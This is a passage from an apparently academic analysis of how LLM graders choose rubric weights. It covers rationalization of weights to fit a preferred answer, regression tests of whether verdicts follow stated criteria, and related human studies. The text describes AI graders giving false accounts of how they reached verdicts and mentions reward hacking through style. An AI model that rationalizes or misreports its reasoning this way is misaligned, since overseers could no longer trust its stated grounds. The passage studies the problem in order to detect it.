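Some systems let the grader choose only from a few levels of importance, such as the 3, 2 and 1 that Fu and colleagues use. Let P be the sum of A's leads on the criteria where A scores higher, and N the sum of B's leads on the criteria where B scores higher. The weights that most favor A give the top level, L, to every criterion where A leads and level 1 to every criterion where B leads. A can therefore win exactly when L × P is greater than N. With three levels, an answer cannot win if its rival's leads add up to at least three times its own.

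The example has P = 0.3 and N = 0.4, so three weight levels still allow either result. Of the 27 ways to assign them, A wins in the 9 where accuracy and clarity get 2 and 1, 3 and 1, or 3 and 2. The size of the steps matters less than whether the scale includes zero. The OECD's website lets users choose whole numbers from 0 to 5, and Lorenz and colleagues found that 19 countries could rank first in 2014 under these weights, as many as under unrestricted weights. Because a zero removes a criterion altogether, they suggest a minimum weight of one.

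Yang and colleagues restrict the weighting model further in the pairwise method that did well in their training experiment. The model only chooses which of two criteria matters more for the question, without giving a number, and the method converts each choice into a fixed ratio. The method presents each pair in both orders and treats conflicting choices as a tie. It also measures how far the comparisons contradict one another, as when accuracy ranks above clarity, clarity above completeness and completeness above accuracy, and repeats them if the contradictions are too great.

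If the ratio is 2 and the model ranks the three criteria without contradiction, A wins in the example exactly when the model considers accuracy more important than clarity. The model's freedom is reduced to this one yes-or-no judgment, which it makes blind, but the judgment still decides the verdict.

**Criteria that an answer must meet.** A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. Some benchmarks prevent this with a gate, a condition that sets the total to zero if the answer fails it. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, keeps the weighted total only if the agent meets every mandatory requirement. *KWBench* (2026), which covers professional work, gives 0.40 for meeting all the mandatory criteria and up to 0.60 more for the rest. It argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it reads.

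*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has gates and a milder check called a blocker, which caps the total score of a program that fails it, for example at 0.60. With that cap, no choice of weights could lift the program over a pass mark of 0.7.

These rules make the verdict depend less on the weights and more on which criteria are labelled essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the total to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or falls short of full marks on two or more. If only accuracy is essential in the example, both answers keep their totals and the weights decide the winner. If only clarity is essential, A gets zero and B wins. If both criteria are essential, both answers get zero. A grader that chooses the essential criteria after reading the answers has as much control over this verdict as one that chooses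 the weights.

### What widens the freedom

Longer rubrics give an answer more chances to lead on at least one criterion. If K criteria are unrelated and ties never occur, the chance that one of two answers leads on all of them is 2 × (1/2)^K. That chance is 1 in 4 for three criteria and 1 in 512 for ten.

Foster and colleagues observed a similar decline in the Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 149 countries. When they grouped its data into two components, 47.4 percent of country pairs kept their order under any weights. The share fell to 4.2 percent with six components and 1.5 percent with ten. The decline comes from disagreement among the components rather than their number, since Foster and colleagues also prove that adding exact copies of a component changes nothing if the copies share its original weight. A long rubric of near-duplicates therefore leaves less room to change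 a verdict than its length suggests.

The dominance guarantee also depends on using the same weights for both answers. Suppose one answer scores 0.7 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, and another is worse on both, with 0.6 and 0.4. A grader that marks them in separate requests could put all the weight on clarity for the first and all of it on accuracy for the second, and the worse answer would win by 0.6 to 0.5.

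Some indices deliberately give each candidate its own weights, a method called "benefit of the doubt". *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organizations use AI models, finds the most favourable weights for each organization, provided that no organization would score above one with those weights. The effect on a ranking can be large. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) tried many ways of combining five indicators for ten invented countries. The technique behind benefit-of-the-doubt scoring had a correlation of only 0.56 with the plain average, while thirteen other methods had correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. The invented data was designed to have strong trade-offs, so differences in real data may be smaller.

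A grader that also writes the criteria can add one on which its favourite leads, which breaks any dominance by the rival. It can also split a criterion in two. With equal weights, B wins the running example by 0.033. If the grader splits accuracy into "correct facts" and "no false statements" and scores A and B on each as it did on accuracy, accuracy gets half the total weight and A wins by 0.05. Splitting also gets around a cap on individual weights, because the cap applies to each half separately.

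Even under fixed weights, changing a criterion score by e changes the margin by w_k × e, where w_k is the criterion's weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A leads by 0.03, so lowering its accuracy score by 0.06 produces a tie. On a scale from 1 to 5, one step is a quarter of the range, so a one-step change in accuracy would change the margin by 0.125, more than four times A's lead.

Graders often differ by that much without intending to favour an answer. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the pass-or-fail marks that two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave to reports by AI research assistants. The models agreed on about 81 percent of the marks for core and supporting criteria, but on only 74 percent for nice-to-have criteria. Fixed weights keep these less reliable marks from counting for much, whereas a grader that sets its own weights can give them more.

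One remedy is to limit how much of the total score depends on a model's marks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a language model marks criteria in only ten of the 100 tasks, and those criteria carry 2 to 25 percent of the weight in their tasks, 8.5 percent on average. Leaving aside gates and caps, a grader that got all of those marks wrong could change a task's score by no more than the weight of those criteria.

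## Rationalization and legitimate judgment told apart

In the running example, reasonable weights can make either answer win. If a grader writes weights that favour A, a reader can't tell whether it weighed the criteria and arrived at A, or preferred A and then chose weights to match. To tell these apart, the reader has to ask what weights the grader would have written if it had preferred B.

### A counterfactual definition

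A grader may already prefer one of two answers before it writes the rubric weights. It is rationalizing if, with the question and both answers unchanged, the opposite preference would have led it to write weights more favourable to the other answer. The preference need not be final, and the grader need not intend to deceive.

Suppose the grader would write weights w_k^A when leaning towards A and w_k^B when leaning towards B. With d_k again standing for A's lead on criterion k, the effect of the leaning on A's margin is

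s = Σ (w_k^A − w_k^B) d_k

The slant is how much A's margin over B changes depending on whether the grader leans towards A or B. For example, a grader might weight accuracy, clarity and completeness at 50, 30 and 20 percent when it leans towards A, and at 40, 40 and 20 percent when it leans towards B. If A's margin is +0.03 with the first weights and −0.04 with the second, the slant is 0.07. A slant doesn't always change the winner. If the weights were instead 60, 20 and 20 percent when the grader leans towards A, and 50, 30 and 20 percent when it leans towards B, the slant would still be 0.07, but A would win both times.

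Nobody can observe a grader leaning both ways on the same occasion. But a researcher can give a language model the same item many times and try to change which way it leans by adding a cue, such as a label naming an answer's source, as later experiments do.

Researchers need to repeat the test because a model may write slightly different weights on every run. Suppose the accuracy weight varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the clarity weight changes by the opposite amount. The margin then varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. If a researcher compares one run under each leaning, the random error in the slant is about 0.05, which could easily hide a true slant of 0.07 or make one appear where none exists. With eight runs under each leaning, the error falls to about 0.018.

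A stable bias is also different from rationalization. A grader that always gives clarity half the weight will sometimes choose a clear wrong answer over a poorly written right one. But it writes the same weights whichever answer it prefers, so its slant is zero, and the bias may even be the reason for the preference.

Some variation in weights is simply good judgment. Safety should count for more in a question about medicines than in one about film history, and a grader that raises it for the medical question is responding to the question. The possibilities differ in what makes the weights change:

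| Explanation | Same item, run again | Different question | Same item, opposite leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Weights vary in no particular direction | The same random variation | No systematic change |
| Stable bias | No change | The same criterion still gets too much weight | No change |
| Weighting that suits the case | No change | Weights change with what matters | No change |
| Rationalization | No change if the leaning is the same | Weights may change | Weights move towards the favoured answer's strengths |

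Real graders can combine legitimate judgment with rationalization. A medical question might give a grader good reason to raise the weight on safety from 10 to 40 percent, and its leaning toward a particular verdict might then move the weight to 45 or 35 percent.

### Hard cases

A grader can learn something from the answers that justifies changing its weights. Suppose a user asks how to treat a cold. Before reading the answers, the grader gives safety 15 percent of the weight, because most advice about colds is harmless. It then finds that one answer recommends two medicines that both contain paracetamol, which together could amount to a dangerous dose. This gives the grader a good reason to raise safety to 40 percent, and also makes it lean towards the other answer.

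The definition holds both the question and the answers fixed. If it held only the question fixed, this grader would appear to be rationalizing, because its weights and its leaning changed together. A researcher could also test the grader by moving the dangerous advice into the other answer. A grader that has learned something about the question will again raise the weight on safety to 40 percent, while a rationalizing grader will raise it only when the fault is in the answer it already disliked.

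Reading the answers can reveal that a criterion matters more than expected. Criteria on which two answers tie cancel out of the margin, so a grader doesn't need to read the answers before setting the weights just to focus on where they differ.

An experienced examiner may see at once that A is better than B, be unable to explain why, and choose weights that make A win. This is rationalization by the definition, because an intuition in favour of B would have led the examiner to choose weights that favour B. Rationalization describes only where the weights came from, and here the verdict is still right because the intuition behind it was correct.

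Fitting weights to verdicts can be legitimate, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's regression, but that does not justify an examiner who fits them to a single verdict. The regression had to reproduce the scores of many answers with the same weights, and it could have failed. An examiner with only one verdict to fit will nearly always succeed, so success is no evidence that the weights are right.

A grader may choose its weights sincerely and then ignore them. For example, it may weight accuracy heavily whichever answer it prefers, yet pick the less accurate one because it likes the tone. The weights are not a rationalization, because the grader's preference did not affect them, but they are still a false account of how it reached its verdict.

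A grader's leaning toward one answer may influence the weights it chooses, or the weights may fail to influence its verdict. Either problem can occur without the other. Changing the leaning tests for the first, and changing only the weights tests for the second. When code computes the total from the weights, as in AdaRubric, the second problem is ruled out. But if the grader in such a system saw the answers before setting the weights, it could still rationalize by choosing weights that make its favourite win.

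### Experiments on people

Psychologists have run something close to this counterfactual test on people. *Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) distinguished justifiable factors, which people think they should take into account, from unjustifiable ones, which they want to take into account but know they shouldn't. An unjustifiable factor can affect a judgment if a justifiable one is "elastic," meaning vague enough to stretch. The weight of clarity is vague in this way, because few people could say whether clarity deserves 30 percent or 40.

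In the four experiments in *Stretching the Truth*, people reported uncertain information that only they could see. They shaded their reports when they had a motive, but the vagueness of the information limited how far they went. If graders behave similarly, they will adjust a weight by ten points more readily than they will give clarity 90 percent of the weight on a medical question.

The best-known experiments on shifting criteria are in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004), where Norton, Vandello and Darley reported six studies of gender and racial bias in hiring and college admissions. Casuistry here means finding acceptable criteria to justify a choice that rests on a questionable criterion. Participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had.

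*Divided Minds, Divided Morals* (Payne and Cameron, 2015) describes one of the hiring studies, in which participants read résumés for a job as a construction foreman, a stereotypically male role. Two candidates stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience. The researchers randomly decided which of the two was a man and which was a woman. Most participants chose the man. They generally cited education as the reason, but when the woman had more education, they cited experience instead.

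The two sets of qualifications stayed the same throughout. Swapping the genders changed which résumé participants preferred, and the importance they gave education changed with it, as the definition requires. However, this result applies to the group. An individual who chose the experienced man may always have valued experience, and we could not tell from that person's answer. Asking people afterwards may not help much, because Payne and Cameron report that decisions of this kind impaired participants' memory of the criteria they had used.

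Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) ran similar experiments on hiring, including one for the job of police chief. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues summarize the results in *Creative destruction in science*. Participants rated male and female candidates much the same on qualities such as toughness and communication skills, but they changed how much those qualities mattered for the job in a way that favoured the man. In a weighted rubric, this bias would appear in the weights rather than the criterion scores. In a further experiment, participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicants' gender, and the discrimination disappeared.

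The main effect has not replicated well. In 2020, Tierney, Uhlmann and colleagues published a much larger study that combined materials from the police-chief experiment and a 2007 follow-up. Overall, the candidates' gender had no effect on the hiring criteria. Male participants this time favoured women, by 0.128 standard deviations, and female participants had almost no preference. Of 194 researchers who forecast the outcome, 184 had expected the men to favour male candidates.

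In the failed replication, participants who considered themselves highly objective did shift the criteria, but in favour of women, the opposite of the original result. They may have been rationalizing in the same way, but to justify a different preference. The support for this is weak, because it comes from one subgroup in a study that found no overall effect on the criteria. Tierney and colleagues think that many of the men had taken part in similar studies before or were anxious not to appear sexist. Either would make the police-chief task a poor test of whether people rationalize, because it would have changed what the men wanted to justify.

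The benefit of committing first has better support, though from a different task. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed a large experiment by Ebersole (2019), in which participants read about two studies comparing home care with day care for young children. One study assigned children to groups at random, and the other matched similar children statistically. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned any results. The other participants tended to reject the method of a study that contradicted their beliefs, but this tendency disappeared among those who had committed first.

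Blind weighting applies the same remedy to graders. The experiment does not show that this remedy improves verdicts, because a person can commit to a bad standard and then apply it consistently.

Ebersole's data also suggest that a prior belief can count as a leaning. Some participants believed that home care was better for children but used day care or intended to, so they had reason to hope that their belief was wrong. An earlier experiment had found that such people favoured whichever method produced the result they hoped for. In Ebersole's larger sample, they favoured the method that supported what they already believed. A grader who expected one answer to be better could behave similarly, even without wanting that result.

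Tierney and colleagues note that this behaviour may be rational. Someone with good evidence that home care is better has some reason to doubt a study that finds otherwise. Likewise, a grader that knows A is correct might reasonably conclude that a criterion on which B wins is a poor guide to quality. But the grader must have independent grounds for believing that A is correct, and it can't then present the weights as additional evidence for A, because that would count the same evidence twice.

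People sometimes adjust their standards before they reach a decision. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) studied hypothetical college admissions in which participants favoured Black candidates over White ones and explained their choices with nonracial information. A second experiment found that such justifications also arose while participants were still evaluating the candidates.

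*Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* follows this process more closely. Participants chose between two job offers and rated each offer's attributes before, during and after the decision. As they decided, they gave higher ratings to the attributes of the job they eventually chose and lower ratings to those of the other. In one experiment, a single attribute that strongly favoured one job set off this shift, but in another the shift occurred without one. In later experiments, participants repeated a task of this kind after six to eight weeks. Their preferences had returned to near their original levels, and they shifted again to support the new choice, whichever job it was.

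These results suggest that a leaning and a set of weights can strengthen each other as they develop. The counterfactual definition still applies, because it depends only on whether a different leaning would have led to different weights.

### The argument in four premises

Whether language models do the same is a separate question, since they may not share people's wish to appear fair. There is nevertheless a general argument for doubting the weights they write:

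1. For contested items, some weights favour each answer.
2. The grader sees the answers before it writes the weights.
3. By then, it already leans towards one answer.
4. Nothing penalizes the grader for writing weights that fit its leaning.

A grader may choose its stated weights to fit a verdict it has already reached, rather than use them to reach the verdict. The argument shows that a grader has the opportunity to do this and that nothing deters it. It does not show that graders actually do it, which would require evidence that changing a grader's leaning changes its weights.

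Whenever each answer leads on at least one criterion, some weights favour each answer. The best objection is that many of those weights are indefensible. Suppose every competent expert would give accuracy a weight of 50 to 70 percent in the running example, and clarity 10 to 20 percent. A's smallest possible margin is then 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.07, so no weights in those ranges favour B.

*Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) uses an economic model to make the objection precise. A decision maker has a real preference and a set of other preferences that can serve as justifications, and can choose an option only if a preference from the set justifies it. For a grader, the set would be the weightings that readers would accept. If some of these weightings favour answer A and others favour answer B, the grader can choose whichever it already prefers, but if they all favour A, it can't justify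 choosing B.

Researchers could settle the question for a given benchmark by asking experts to set weights blind, then calculating how often the range of those weights allows either answer to win. If experts' weights run from 35 to 55 percent for accuracy and from 25 to 40 percent for clarity, A's margin can range from −0.055 to +0.065. A grader could then defend either verdict with weights that some expert would have chosen.

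The argument that the grader sees the answers before setting the weights applies only to sighted graders, not to AdaRubric or DeepResearch Bench. Even for sighted graders, one can object that the answers contain useful information, as in the paracetamol case, and that a grader that must ignore them may set worse weights.

To distinguish rationalization from legitimate judgment, researchers could have the same grader write weights before and after seeing the answers, then apply both sets to the same criterion scores. If the weights written after seeing the answers produce verdicts that match experts' more often, the grader probably learned something useful from the answers. If those weights mainly widen the winning answer's margin without improving accuracy, rationalization becomes more likely. Only a test that changes which answer the grader initially favors, while keeping the answers the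 same, could confirm it.

**The grader already leans one way.** Someone might object that a language model has no opinion until it writes one, and that choosing criteria and weights may be how it works out which answer is better. The job-offer experiments lend this objection some support, because people's standards and choices developed together.

A researcher can interrupt the model just before it writes the weights and make it choose immediately. If these early choices predict the final verdicts no better than chance, the premise that the model already has a preference is probably false. Frequent agreement would support the premise but wouldn't prove that the early preference shaped the weights, because a plainly better answer will win at both points. The test is informative on items where the early choice differs from the winner under blind weights. If the early choice wins under the sighted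 weights on most of these items, this suggests the preference came first.

RM-R1's training nearly satisfies the premise that nothing penalizes a grader for choosing weights to fit the verdict it already leans toward. The grader loses reward when such weights support a wrong verdict, but it loses just as much when honestly chosen weights lead to a wrong verdict, and it loses nothing when convenient weights support a correct one.

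A better objection is that the lack of a penalty doesn't create an incentive. Writing the usual weights for a type of question may be easier for a model than working out which weights suit the answer it favours, and the reward doesn't encourage the extra work. Measuring the slant at several points during training would help test this. If the slant grows, that would mean training encourages convenient weights even though no part of the reward specifies them. A slant near zero throughout would support the objection.

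People who have justified a decision by citing a criterion may find it awkward to dismiss that criterion later. In *Colorblindness and Diversity*, participants justified choosing Black candidates for college by citing nonracial criteria. White participants, who were more concerned about appearing colorblind, were more likely than others to keep using those criteria in later decisions. A grader that starts afresh on each item doesn't face this pressure to be consistent, unless its developers store the rubric weights and reuse them.

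### Wrong verdicts and worthless records

Rationalization can produce wrong verdicts, and it can make the written weights useless as a record of how the grader decided. These two harms don't always occur together.

Whether rationalization makes the verdicts less accurate depends on how often the grader's first impression is right. Imagine 100 contested items on which the first impression is right 70 times, while weights written without regard to it would pick the right answer 65 times. If the grader always fits its weights to the impression, it gets 70 right, and a reform that prevents rationalization loses five correct verdicts. If the two figures were swapped, the reform would gain five. A grader's accuracy, high or low, therefore doesn't show how much it rationalizes.

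If a grader would have chosen different weights had it leaned the other way, the weights it recorded do not describe a standard it applied, even when its verdict is right. A grader that honestly overvalues clarity still leaves a useful record of its mistake, because a reader can see that clarity had half the weight, object to it and recalculate the total.

An auditor who reads one judgment at a time will have trouble detecting rationalization. In the foreman study, education and experience were both respectable reasons, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers compared participants' choices with those of others who had seen the genders swapped. Comparing several choices is not always enough. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* discusses a person who chooses which film to watch and whether to sit with a disabled person. Under an earlier model of rationalization, an analyst who knows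 all the person's choices can conclude only that they prefer one film to the other, and cannot tell whether they are avoiding the disabled person.

How much each harm matters depends on what people do with the judgment. A training system that uses only the final choice isn't harmed if the stated weights aren't the ones the grader used, as long as the choice is right. A student appealing a grade needs to know what actually counted against the essay. A developer who reads that an answer lost on clarity may spend weeks making the model's prose clearer, when the grader had marked the answer down for its length.

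## Whether verdicts follow the grader's own criteria and weights

A researcher can find out which criteria counted in a grader's verdicts by comparing the verdicts with its scores on each criterion. If answers with high marks for accuracy usually win, and high marks for clarity make no difference, then accuracy has a large effective weight and clarity a small one, whatever weights the grader wrote down.

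### Recovering weights from verdicts

The usual method is linear regression, which Rao and Callison-Burch used to recover the teaching assistants' points scheme. Psychologists who study human judgment call it policy capturing. Suppose a grader has compared many pairs of answers, and positive numbers mean that it favoured answer A. The model for item number i is

o_i = β_0 + Σ β_j f_ij + ε_i

Here o_i is the verdict, f_ij is the grader's mark on criterion j, and ε_i is the error. The regression estimates the coefficients β_j. If the criteria share a scale and no coefficient is negative, dividing each β_j by the sum of the coefficients gives the effective weights.

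R² measures how well the formula fits. Guessing the average verdict for every item produces some total squared error, and R² is the share of that error that the formula removes. If the formula reduces the error from 200 to 50, R² is 0.75, and 25 percent of the variance in the verdicts remains unexplained.

A high R² shows that verdicts follow the marks in a regular way, but not that the grader used its stated weights. A grader that states a weight of 70 percent for accuracy but always gives it 10 percent can have an R² of 1. So can a grader that picks answer A first and then raises its marks on every criterion. A low R² could come from random error, a criterion missing from the list, or weights that change from item to item.

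### Style and correctness in older graders

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied what graders do with several criteria and no stated priorities. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a grader compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. They changed the instructions so that the grader also judged correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They then correlated each model's score on a criterion with its overall score, and averaged the results over four graders from OpenAI and Anthropic:

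| Criterion | Correlation with overall score (Pearson) |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that graders reweight the criteria without being told to, and they use the term "stylistic reward hacking" for models that score well by exploiting the graders' preference for style. But correlations between criterion scores and overall scores don't establish how heavily graders weighted each criterion. Completeness also tracked the overall score closely, so we can't tell from them how much of the credit was for style. Most models had nearly the same safety score, and a criterion on which candidates barely differ can't change a ranking much even if it has a heavy weight.

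A second experiment gives more direct evidence because it altered the answers. The researchers introduced one kind of fault at a time throughout the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini grade them again. Making the wording repetitive and bland lowered the model's score by 8 percent, and changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by 13 percent. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63 percent, although conciseness was one of the criteria. A sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 percent, which would reduce a score of 50 to 2.

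These losses show that tone could matter far more to this grader than a factual error. They do not give the exact ratio of the two weights, because the sarcastic rewrite affected the whole answer and the planted error only one fact. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed some of the errors, and it would not have penalized those however much weight it gave to correctness.

### How much the criterion scores explain

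*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) moved from the scores of whole models to individual judgments. It used the same benchmark and five criteria, with four graders: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B.

The prompt required the grader to compare the answers on each criterion, with a brief justification and one of five labels from "A much better" to "B much better". Next, the grader had to consider how serious each fault was and how to weight the judgments "for this particular task and knowledge domain" ("is factuality more important here than style, or vice versa?"). Finally, the grader gave an overall verdict on the same five-point scale. This is sighted weighting, but the grader did not have to write down any numerical weights.

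The researchers fitted the linear model above, and then a polynomial model with more terms:

o_i = β_0 + Σ β_j f_ij + Σ β_jj f_ij² + Σ_(j<l) β_jl f_ij f_il + ε_i

The squared terms let a very bad mark count for more than its distance from the average would suggest. The products let one criterion matter more when another is high or low, for example when good style earns credit only if the answer is correct. With five criteria, the linear model has six coefficients and the polynomial has 21. Feuer and colleagues call the higher of the two R² values schematic adherence.

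| Grader | Linear R² | Polynomial R² | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

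The polynomial model adds less than 0.04 to any R², so a fixed rule with simple exceptions explains little more than a weighted sum does. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, all five marks together barely predicted the verdict.

Some of this may come from how the software read the output. If it could not find a mark, it recorded a tie. This happened for about 13 percent of DeepSeek's marks in one no-reasoning setting and 17 percent in the other, and for 33 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety marks. A false tie on one criterion weakens the link between marks and verdict. But if the software failed to read a whole judgment and recorded ties throughout, the marks and verdict would agree perfectly, strengthening the link. The failures could therefore have raised or lowered R². They cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's result, since its failure rate was only 0.06 percent.

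When the researchers converted the verdicts into the benchmark's final ranking, the linear R² rose to 0.998. They argue that the ranking method hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. Averaging explains much of the increase. If the unexplained part of a single verdict is random and has a standard deviation of 1 point, its average over 500 questions has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045 points. Averaging therefore removes most of the randomness while preserving the differences between good and bad models. This also explains how style could correlate almost perfectly with the overall score in the 2024 study while the five criteria together left so many individual verdicts unexplained a year later.

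### Criteria that rise and fall together

Feuer and colleagues found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four graders. They conclude that the graders barely distinguish the criteria.

Such correlations make separate weights very hard to recover. If accuracy and style always received the same mark, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give the same totals as weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and a researcher could not tell from any number of verdicts which weights the grader had used. At a correlation of 0.93 between every pair of five criteria, the marks differ just enough to estimate the weights, but the variance of each coefficient is about 11 times what it would be with unrelated criteria. The researcher would need about 11 times as many items for the same precision. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which fits the verdicts of 19 graders to 87 attributes, also warns that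 correlated predictors affect its coefficients.

Recovered weights can be unreliable for people too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated how much features of an AI model's response affected each participant's ratings. When the researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of only 0.021. The reasons participants reported were far more consistent, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76. If stated and recovered weights disagree, the error may be in the recovered ones.

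High correlations between criteria can occur even when the grader is competent. The models in one of the 2025 settings ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. OPT-125M's answers are probably worse than GPT-4's in almost every way, so any competent grader's marks would be correlated across criteria.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) shows how much such statistics depend on the answers being graded. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers on ten pass-or-fail criteria each, and a standard measure of how consistently the criteria rank the answers was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for error-free marks. In simulations that held the grader's error rate constant, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68. R² is also a share of variance, so the same grader could have a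 higher R² on answers that vary widely in quality than on answers that are about equally good.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined 12 graders on 2,377 student essays to separate halo effects from real differences in quality. The method estimates each essay's quality and each grader's severity, then checks whether the remaining errors are correlated across criteria. They were, but there was no credible evidence that they were more correlated than the errors of trained human raters. Marking each criterion in a separate request cut the halo effect by about half.

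Some graders can distinguish criteria well, so the collapse that Feuer and colleagues observed is not inevitable. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two graders separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as human experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers. Gemma 3's marks for consistency and fluency tended to move in opposite directions.

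Correlated criteria don't explain the low R² values, however. Correlation makes it hard to tell how much each criterion contributes to the prediction, but the criteria together can still predict the verdict well.

### Weights that differ from item to item

A single regression over all the items assumes that the grader used the same weights throughout. The 2025 prompt told graders to vary the weights by thinking about what mattered for each task. A grader that followed this instruction perfectly could therefore receive a poor score for schematic adherence.

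Suppose a grader marks only accuracy and style, and the two marks are unrelated. It bases its verdict entirely on accuracy for half the questions and entirely on style for the other half. Every verdict follows exactly from the weights the grader chose for that question, but the regression gives a weight of 0.5 for each criterion and an R² of 0.5. If the weights are instead 0.7 and 0.3 for half the questions and the reverse for the rest, R² is 0.86.

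The size of this effect has a limit. Suppose that the K criteria have equally variable marks, every pair has the same correlation ρ, and the grader sets its weights without regard to the marks. R² is lowest if the grader puts all the weight on one criterion, picked at random for each question. The verdict then varies as much as a single mark, which we can call a variance of 1. The best the regression can do is to predict the average of all K marks, which has a variance of 1/K + (1 − 1/K)ρ. The unexplained share is what remains:

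1 − R² = (1 − 1/K)(1 − ρ)

With five criteria, a grader that puts all the weight on one chosen at random leaves 80 percent of the variation in its verdicts unexplained if the marks are unrelated, 40 percent if their correlation is 0.5, and 5.6 percent if it is 0.93. More moderate weights leave less unexplained. With a correlation of 0.5, a grader that gives a randomly chosen criterion 60 percent of the weight and the other four 10 percent each leaves about 14 percent unexplained.

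Changing weights could therefore account for much of GPT-4o-mini's unexplained 26 percent, depending on how strongly its marks were correlated. They can't fully account for the 87 to 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, which is above the limit even for unrelated criteria. If the correlations of 0.93 hold across individual judgments, changing weights could explain only about 6 percentage points of this. If they hold only across the models' average scores, we can't tell from them how much changing weights could explain. The calculation also ignores rounding to the five-point scale, which adds some error.

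In their appendix, Feuer and colleagues define measures that bear on this objection, including two of how unevenly the effective weights are spread. Weight disparity is the standard deviation of the coefficients' absolute values divided by their mean. It is 0 for five equal weights, and 1 if one criterion has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each. Weight entropy is −Σ p_j log p_j, where p_j is a coefficient's share of the total. It is highest when the weights are equal, at 1.61 in the first case, and falls to 1.23 in the second.

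Context stability tests whether the weights change. The researchers would group similar questions, run a separate regression for each of the c groups, and calculate

CS = 1 − (1 / (c(c − 1))) Σ_(i<j) ‖β⁽ⁱ⁾ − β⁽ʲ⁾‖²

where the last part is the squared distance between the weights of two groups. If correctness and style have weights of 0.6 and 0.1 for coding questions and the reverse for creative writing, and nothing else differs, context stability is 0.75. A low value alongside a good fit within each group would suggest that the grader adapts its weights to the question. The published results give R² for each grader but no corresponding table of context stability. Even this measure would miss weights that differ between two questions in the same group.

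The objection also matters for the remedy proposed in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026). The paper treats the unexplained share of the variance as a form of bias and limits its effect by compressing the grader's scores and adding random noise. If some of that variance comes from weights that suit the question, the remedy blurs good judgments along with bad ones. The experiments use the same four graders as in 2025, so they don't show how newer models behave.

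### Stated priorities when the question stays the same

If every item asks the same question, a grader has little legitimate reason to change its weights. Freedman and Toni (2026) used such a design in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, although their models chose between short profiles and did not grade answers. In one task, a model had to pick which of two drugs would improve patients' health more over five years. Each drug was rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and each was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model named its choice and the single attribute that mattered most.

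The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which models choices between two options, to 400 such problems and tested it on 100 others. To find what drove a choice, they multiplied each attribute's coefficient by the difference between the options on that attribute. For example, if safety has a coefficient of 0.8 and one drug leads by two levels, safety contributes 1.6. If efficacy has a coefficient of 1.2 and one drug leads by one level, efficacy contributes 1.2, so safety is the main driver despite its smaller coefficient.

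Across three subjects and eight model settings, the regression predicted 80.4 percent of choices, but the attribute the model named matched the driver identified by the regression only 61.0 percent of the time. The match rate ranged from 36.8 percent for GPT-5-nano without reasoning, choosing software, to 85.2 percent for GPT-5-mini with reasoning, choosing policies. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they were not naming attributes at random. Some mismatches are probably harmless, because two attributes may contribute almost equally, making either a fair answer.

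Models can also report numerical weights with some accuracy. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate the choices of 100 invented characters. One character buying a condo, for example, had randomly generated weights for ceiling height, floor area and three other attributes. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

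The researchers recovered each model's effective weights by regression and, in separate conversations, had the model report them. The reported and recovered weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

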